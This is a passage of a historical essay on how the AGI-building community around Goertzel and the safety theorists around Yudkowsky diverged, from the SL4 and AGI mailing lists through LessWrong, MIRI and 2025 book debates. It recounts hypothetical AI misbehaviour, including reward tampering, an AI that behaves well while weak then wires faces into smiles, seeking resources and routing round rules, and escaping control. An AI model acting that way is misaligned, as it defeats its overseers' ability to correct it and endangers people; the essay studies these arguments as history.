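Other readers of the list were divided. One thought Yudkowsky had called Loosemore a stupid troll instead of addressing his arguments, and remembered SL4's traffic falling for months afterwards. Another thought Yudkowsky was basically right about the psychology but that the ban was out of proportion, since a member who had misunderstood arguments about Gödel for years had never been banned. A third, who read the debate later, concluded that Loosemore mostly knew his subject but was at the very least extremely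 imprecise.

Whatever Yudkowsky's reasons, he was both the moderator and Loosemore's main opponent. He could have asked someone else to decide on the ban without asking anyone to referee the scientific question.

### The AGI list and its Singularity companion

Loosemore kept posting to the AGI list. In July 2008 he took part in a thread on how the brain keeps track of which features belong to the same object, which turned into a quarrel about forward and backward chaining, two methods of automated reasoning. A program using forward chaining starts from known facts and works out what follows from them, while one using backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for facts that would support it. Ed Porter (2008) had suggested that without an order in time the difference might be somewhat arbitrary. Loosemore replied that this was incorrect, but attributed the remark to another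 member, Jim Bromer.

The two then argued about whether Loosemore had been unfair. When a third member, Mark Waser, sided with Loosemore, Porter accused Waser of venting his spleen and said he generally didn't read his posts. Porter also skipped many of Loosemore's posts, though he admitted that "despite all his pompous BS" Loosemore occasionally wrote something thoughtful. Nobody in the exchange called for a moderator.

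Abram Demski, another member, answered the technical question with the example of an alarm that sounds if and only if there is a fire. The rule works equally well in both directions, but a forward chainer given the fact that there is a fire infers that the alarm is sounding, while a backward chainer asked whether the alarm is sounding checks for a fire. The difference is in what the program starts with, so it doesn't depend on time or on which half of the rule comes first. Porter wasn't sure he understood, and asked for evidence that this was the accepted definition.

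The subject was practical for people designing reasoning programs, but most of the messages were about who had been rude to whom. A different thread appalled another reader, who wasn't a member. In it, someone speculated that many neurons die at around age 12 because of "insufficiently precise dimensional tagging", and that the main difference between a newborn and a complete AGI is a knowledge of physics. Goertzel's repeated replies to such posts upset the reader most. This is weak evidence about the list as a whole, because the reader had gone to it after seeing someone describe most would-be AGI builders as utterly unsuited to the task, and had picked out one of the most ridiculous passages. But the replies do suggest that Goertzel was willing to engage with people whom a stricter moderator might have removed.

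Other posts were more careful. A member who signed as Jan recommended AIXI as inspiration to someone looking for a simple approach, but agreed that good approximations are hopeless beyond toy problems. Jan attached notes on several video lectures. One lecture shows an approximation of AIXI learning to play Pac-Man with no built-in knowledge of the game except a way to score results. The approximation uses data compression to learn and random search to plan.

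The notes also list objections to AIXI from another video. The first is that the agent has no representation of itself, which the notes call "not a serious flaw". This was close to the weakness Yudkowsky had tried to expose in 2003 with his game against a copy. The second is that the agent might tamper with its own reward signal. The notes describe this as a danger to the agent's long-term survival and don't mention any danger to people.

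Goertzel also ran a separate list for discussing the Singularity, so topics that SL4 covered in one list were divided between two. He later dated the Singularity list to 2004, which may be too early. The former SL4 member who remembered traffic falling after the ban also remembered Goertzel making a new list, to which many people switched. If that was the Singularity list, it began in the second half of 2006. Hibbard's message of 7 June 2006 is weak evidence for the later date, because none of the four addresses he sent it to was a Goertzel list about the Singularity.

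### People who used both lists

Hibbard sent his message to both SL4 and the AGI list, and the 2004 thread on the Gödel machine apparently went to both as well. A person's posts over time are better evidence of which lists they read regularly than a cross-posted message, since someone can copy a list without following it.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky clearly used both lists, as did Legg before he co-founded DeepMind. Wei Dai also used both, and later helped preserve SL4's messages. Loosemore was on SL4 until he was banned and on the AGI list two years later, and he went on to write a book chapter with Goertzel. Demski was on the AGI list in 2008. When Muehlhauser and Loosemore argued in 2012, Demski suggested that they stop, and both agreed. He later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the renamed Singularity Institute.

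The evidence that others used both lists is weaker. Rogers debated Goertzel on the AGI list in 2002, and Voss had announced his workshops to the Extropians, so neither example shows someone using both.

These examples show that people who wanted to build AGI and people who wanted a theory of safety first were reading and answering each other until at least 2006, so unfamiliarity with each other's arguments doesn't explain the split. The examples can't show what proportion of either list's members used the other, because the archives record only people who posted. They also overrepresent members who went on to important work in AI, since their later careers are a large part of why people look for their names in the archives.

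### The end of SL4 and the later AGI list

On 13 March 2011 a member proposed formally closing SL4, which he described as long defunct. The few people who responded disagreed. In a second message, he compared its traffic with that of newer sites and found that LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had helped to start, was about 1,000 times as active. He promised to stay another month and then unsubscribed, reporting that only spam had arrived since his second message. Discussion on SL4 had ended, whether or not anyone formally closed the list that year.

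SL4 declined partly because subscribing was inconvenient. One person with an idea to publicise was willing to subscribe but thought that many potential readers wouldn't bother, so posted it as a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias. The ban may also have hurt the list, though it can't explain a decline that continued for years.

The member who wanted SL4 closed also wanted its messages kept. He estimated that keeping the web address until 2070 would cost more than $600, doubted that Yudkowsky would pay, and guessed that the site would be gone by 2030 at the latest. Wei Dai offered to load the archive into Google Groups, but his copy went back only to 2002. He had asked Yudkowsky for the original files a few years earlier and got no answer. Someone supplied a copy of the website dated 15 May 2011, but Dai still wanted the raw email so that he wouldn't have to convert thousands of web pages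 back into messages. A web copy of the archive, generated in July 2013, survives on Dai's site.

The AGI list outlived SL4. In a later notice Goertzel wrote that both his lists were "still rolling along". The page for joining them had been offline for years, and he put up a new one. By then John Rose was helping him run and moderate the AGI list, and Giulio Prisco and Amara Angelica were doing the same for the Singularity list. Goertzel conceded that social networks had made mailing lists less important, but thought email would outlast any particular network. It is unclear how much discussion the AGI list still carries in 2026.

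| | SL4 | AGI list |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The Singularity and Friendly AI | Designing AGI, with a separate list for the Singularity |
| Moderator | Yudkowsky | Goertzel, later with John Rose |
| Treatment of Loosemore | Banned in August 2006 | Still posting in July 2008 |
| Readers' complaints | Repetition, too little moderation, an excessive ban | Personal quarrels, poor posts that Goertzel indulged |
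| Later history | Only spam by 2011; archive preserved | Continued after SL4 went quiet |

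## The division in Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, 2006 to the present

In November 2006, three months after he banned Loosemore, Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, a new group blog about human rationality. Its other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the starting material for LessWrong, a community site, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog. Goertzel meanwhile focused on conferences and code. The two camps now had separate venues, although Yudkowsky's institute had made Goertzel its Director of Research in 2008.

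### Teaching people to reason first

LessWrong's history of itself explains the move as a reaction to SL4. On this account, Yudkowsky was often annoyed and disappointed that people on the list couldn't think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and failed. He then went largely quiet to do research, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach reasoning until enough people could help. A former SL4 member remembers frustrating him so much over basic Bayesian reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to the theorem. The claim that he went quiet is doubtful, at least for 2006, when he argued at length with Hibbard in June and with Loosemore in August.

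Two of his posts from September 2008 partly support the story. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled trying to argue with would-be AGI builders one at a time. He more or less convinced one, an admirer of evolutionary algorithms, who then lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this reaction was too proud. He had avoided reacting that way himself in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. He decided he had to stop and say he wasn't ready, and he dated his training as a rationalist from then. His interest in better reasoning therefore began with his own mistake, four years before the blog. That mistake is probably the "practice loss" he mentioned to Goertzel in 2003, when he wanted Goertzel to stop in the same way.

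*Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a lunch at an early AGI conference with the head of a funded corporate project, who turned out to be a creationist. After that, Yudkowsky stopped thinking of AGI researchers as having fallen short of an ideal, since most of them had never had it. He rated the typical attendee above the average mainstream AI researcher but well below the leading mainstream researchers. He was harsher about the "completely hopeless ordinary programmers" who joined the AGI mailing list wanting to build a very large semantic net, a network of linked concepts. No one of them worried him individually, but he worried that together they might accumulate partial successes until something worked.

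In these posts he complained about builders at conferences and on Goertzel's list, but he didn't say that they were why he started blogging. He came closer to saying so in 2011, when he said that after a few years of "beating my head against the wall" trying to involve other people, he had gone back to explain the basics they needed to follow the advanced arguments. So the site's account is roughly right about his motive, but his frustration wasn't only with SL4.

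LessWrong also had practical advantages over email. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) told another mailing list that he now spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong. He liked its voting on posts and comments, its threaded discussions, and its fairly strict standards of clarity and logic. He warned that newcomers were expected to know about Bayesian reasoning and cognitive biases before posting, and especially before getting into arguments. SL4 members had been expected to be comfortable with the Singularity as a subject, whereas people joining LessWrong had to learn a particular way of reasoning, which probably did little to attract those who just wanted to discuss an AGI design.

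### The smile example for a new audience

In *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which he posted on 24 August 2008, Yudkowsky reused some of his arguments from the mailing lists. He quoted the 2001 passage by Hibbard that he had criticised there, repeated the molecular smiley faces, the tank story and the two sets of training data, and added a calculation.

A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts every image into "smile" or "not a smile", which makes 2^N possible concepts. Each new labelled image rules out half of those that remain, so after k images

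2^(N − k)

concepts still fit. A hundred photographs hardly make a difference. The learner's choice depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference among rules that fit the data equally well, and this may not match what the trainer had in mind.

The calculation proves that examples alone can't determine a concept. But it applies to every learner, including a child learning the word "dog", so it can't show that an AI would choose badly. To show that, Yudkowsky argued that when people use a concept like "smile" to say what they want, its boundaries depend on their values in cases nobody has considered yet. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, for example, wouldn't teach an AI whether it is murder to switch off a brain-damaged patient's life support, because no one in ancient Greece was on life support.

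He added that even a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough. While the AI was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it was more powerful, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. He had described the same silent failure to Goertzel in 2003, using a different goal.

This version presented Hibbard's case less fully than the lists had. Yudkowsky dismissed Hibbard's 2004 revision in a few sentences and left out Hibbard's argument that making an AI "more likely" to stay friendly might be the best anyone could do. At the end he linked to the original discussion and told readers, "You already got the important parts."

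### Conferences, code and a shared project

Goertzel told Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that he made no big push to build a community until 2005, when he began working with Bruce Klein. Klein was a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, and Goertzel convinced him that AGI could solve the biology of ageing. Klein had trouble raising money from investors and decided that they should first raise the profile of AGI. In 2006 they held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which they paid for from their own limited funds, with Klein covering most of the costs.

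At the workshop Goertzel realised how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, or even projects, that they kept quiet about to protect their reputations. The first full conference was held at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the conferences became annual. Goertzel wanted them to be open to any approach to AGI, whatever he thought of it. He approached researchers individually, invited keynote speakers who didn't think of themselves as AGI researchers, and built a mailing list for publicity, partly by searching other conferences' websites for people who had given related papers.

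The camps were still in contact. Yudkowsky went to AGI conferences, and Goertzel spoke at the Singularity Institute's Singularity Summits. In 2008 the institute and Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente code. This is evidence against the view that the theorists had broken with the builders by then, since the institute was paying for AGI code without first having a theory of Friendliness.

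Goertzel's role as Director of Research was smaller than the title suggests. According to Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he took the title while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and never directed any of the institute's other research. They occasionally discussed working together more closely, but never did. The relationship weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. Goertzel gave up the title some time after the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, but he stayed on as an adviser. In 2025 he remembered holding the post in the "early aughts", which is several years too early.

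Yudkowsky had not changed his mind about Goertzel's design. In January 2005 he had written that if Novamente ever succeeded, "we all die". When LessWrong members later asked how the institute could have such a research director, he replied that he and Goertzel each considered the other mostly harmless. When one member asked whether he thought so because Goertzel was reasonably sane about the risks or because Goertzel seemed unlikely to succeed, Yudkowsky said it was entirely the second. He complained elsewhere that critics had demanded code and academic credentials, that the institute had supplied OpenCog and Professor Goertzel, and that nothing had changed. The joint project is good evidence that the two sides could cooperate, but not that they agreed.

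### The "Scary Idea"

By the time Goertzel published his essay on 29 October 2010, the argument had become personal. He had written a blog post about his AGI project, and people influenced by the institute had left many comments saying they hoped it would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust".

He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that developing advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four things he had often heard:

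1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI was provably Friendly at the start, a hard takeoff will probably produce something that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

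Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He disagreed more with the other claims. He thought human values were robust, because they had already changed a great deal and taken many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong sense of how a takeoff would turn out if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so, and he expected to find out from experiments.

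His main complaint was that the institute's supporters had gone from "possible" to "likely" without an argument. This is a fair criticism, but it leaves a lot of risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hard takeoff has a 30% chance of happening and a 30% chance of killing everyone if it does. The risk from that route is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09,

or 9%. Nobody would call that "highly likely", yet it would justify a great deal of safety research. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity and that AGI ethics was very important. What he rejected was holding up AGI until someone had a proof.

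He also doubted that a proof was feasible. Any proof would rest on current physics, which might change, and on a precise definition of "safe", which nobody had. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable.

His alternative was to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then choose among options such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He was more worried that malicious people would misuse the early systems, or rush to turn them into a superhuman AGI that did harm of its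 own accord.

One LessWrong reader reasonably asked whether that last danger was different from the Scary Idea. If careless people could turn Goertzel's early systems into an AGI that escaped control, his programme might lead to the outcome he was calling speculative, whatever his intentions. He could answer that security and gradual development would help, but these measures would have to restrain everyone who could use the systems.

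Another reader compared an AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in situations nobody has tested. If the programmers haven't tested whether a self-improving AGI will spare humanity, they should expect bugs there too. Letting the AGI repair itself wouldn't necessarily help, because its repair routine might be faulty, and the AGI might not agree with the programmers about what counts as a bug. This reply gives a reason to expect failure without assuming that anyone would pick a mind at random. It is weaker against Goertzel's plan to test early systems, unless the important failures appear only when the system is too powerful to correct.

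Readers also disputed his point about values. They thought it would be harder for programmers to give an AI human values properly than to keep those values from drifting later. Several agreed with him, however, that the institute should be able to point to one clear statement of its case.

### Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012–2013

In January 2012 Muehlhauser, by then running the institute, began a written debate with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with views they shared, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. Goertzel complained that the institute's supporters kept telling him that a random mind would be unfriendly, although he proposed to build a mind with a human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, and to raise it with care. When he pressed them, he said, they argued only that the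 risk wasn't zero. Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to try to write one, and then to defend whatever he ended up believing.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses a paper by Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel said that this might be true, but that the question was what was likely in practice. He proposed instead an "interdependency thesis", that more intelligent systems would tend to have some goals and not others. He thought that an AI built only to calculate the digits of pi, for example, would very likely end up with a less idiotic goal.

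A reader replied that pi can clearly hold an intelligent mind's attention, since plenty of intelligent people devote themselves to it. The example weakens Goertzel's intuition about which goals are too stupid to last, but it doesn't refute his broader claim that building and educating an AI will make some goals more likely than others.

They also disagreed about Bostrom's claim that many different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. Goertzel thought that this would apply only if something like natural selection produced the AIs. Muehlhauser replied that it follows from planning, because a system that works out how to achieve its goal will find that resources help, and may find ways round rules that prevent it from getting them. He was right that planning is enough without evolution. Goertzel's better objection was that Bostrom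 had claimed this only for a "wide range" of goals and situations, which doesn't show that the systems people build will fall within that range.

Goertzel ended by saying that both sides had strong intuitions and much weaker arguments, and he included in this his own belief that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that stopping someone else's requires an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He acknowledged that Muehlhauser hadn't asked to stop anything.

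The following year Muehlhauser, whose institute was now called MIRI, asked Goertzel for advice on creating a field of Friendly AI research. Goertzel said the name was unlikely to catch on with researchers in universities or industry, and that he leaned towards "beneficial". He asked whether a hidden group of researchers already wanted to work on the subject, as had been the case with AGI, and said the job would be harder without one. He recommended a conference that was open to many disciplines and didn't assume MIRI's approach was the most promising, preferably with a co-organiser who had a reputation for being more inclusive. He also wanted closer links with people who made things, and warned that a field of philosophers and abstract mathematicians would attract few others. He also suggested a popular book, which he was fairly sure Yudkowsky could write very well.

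### The parties since 2025

Yudkowsky did write a popular book, with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, but not the one Goertzel had hoped for. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban on building one. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, calls this an extreme proposal to outlaw promising AI progress. Calling for a ban is a big change for Yudkowsky, who in 2008 was telling journalists that it was too early to talk about regulation and in 2011 still hoped to finish his theory, write the program and run the AI himself.

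Goertzel replied on 1 October 2025 with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, in which he repeated his complaint about the leap from "possible" to "almost certain" and said that AGIs would be humanity's "mind children", not random minds. As newer evidence, he pointed out that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that training can influence the behaviour of large language models, which suggested to him that AIs can learn values. Neither observation answers the old worry about silent failure. Mammals evolved to care for their young, which an AI has not done, and a model that behaves well in training may have learned something other than what its trainers intended.

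Goertzel also claimed that Yudkowsky and Soares treat beneficial AGI as impossible. One of his readers pointed out that their prediction is about AI built with something like current techniques. The distinction matters because Goertzel doesn't expect larger language models to become AGI and is working on a different architecture, Hyperon. He thinks some combination of technologies will probably produce AGI around 2029. He wants many people to develop and govern it openly, and fears that alarm about extinction will put a small elite in control or lead people to do the work in secret. He also remains skeptical of safety proofs, and in May 2024 he published a post called *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*.

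In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025) recommended the reply on two mailing lists the same day. He remembered being on a list with both men in the late 1990s.

The largest AI companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, both build advanced systems and employ researchers to make them safe, so they don't fit neatly into either camp. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had argued for something similar in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post about his own folly. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that a solution would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Another reader replied that there was no point in building AGI faster without knowing that the result would be good.

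The companies have made it normal for the same organisation to do both kinds of work, and much of their safety research involves studying existing systems, as Goertzel recommended. They haven't settled whether that is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop, while some builders are as impatient with them as Goertzel was in 2010. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reproduces a reply from Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Mechanize complains, much as Goertzel did, that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer. It chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book because the book came closest to one.
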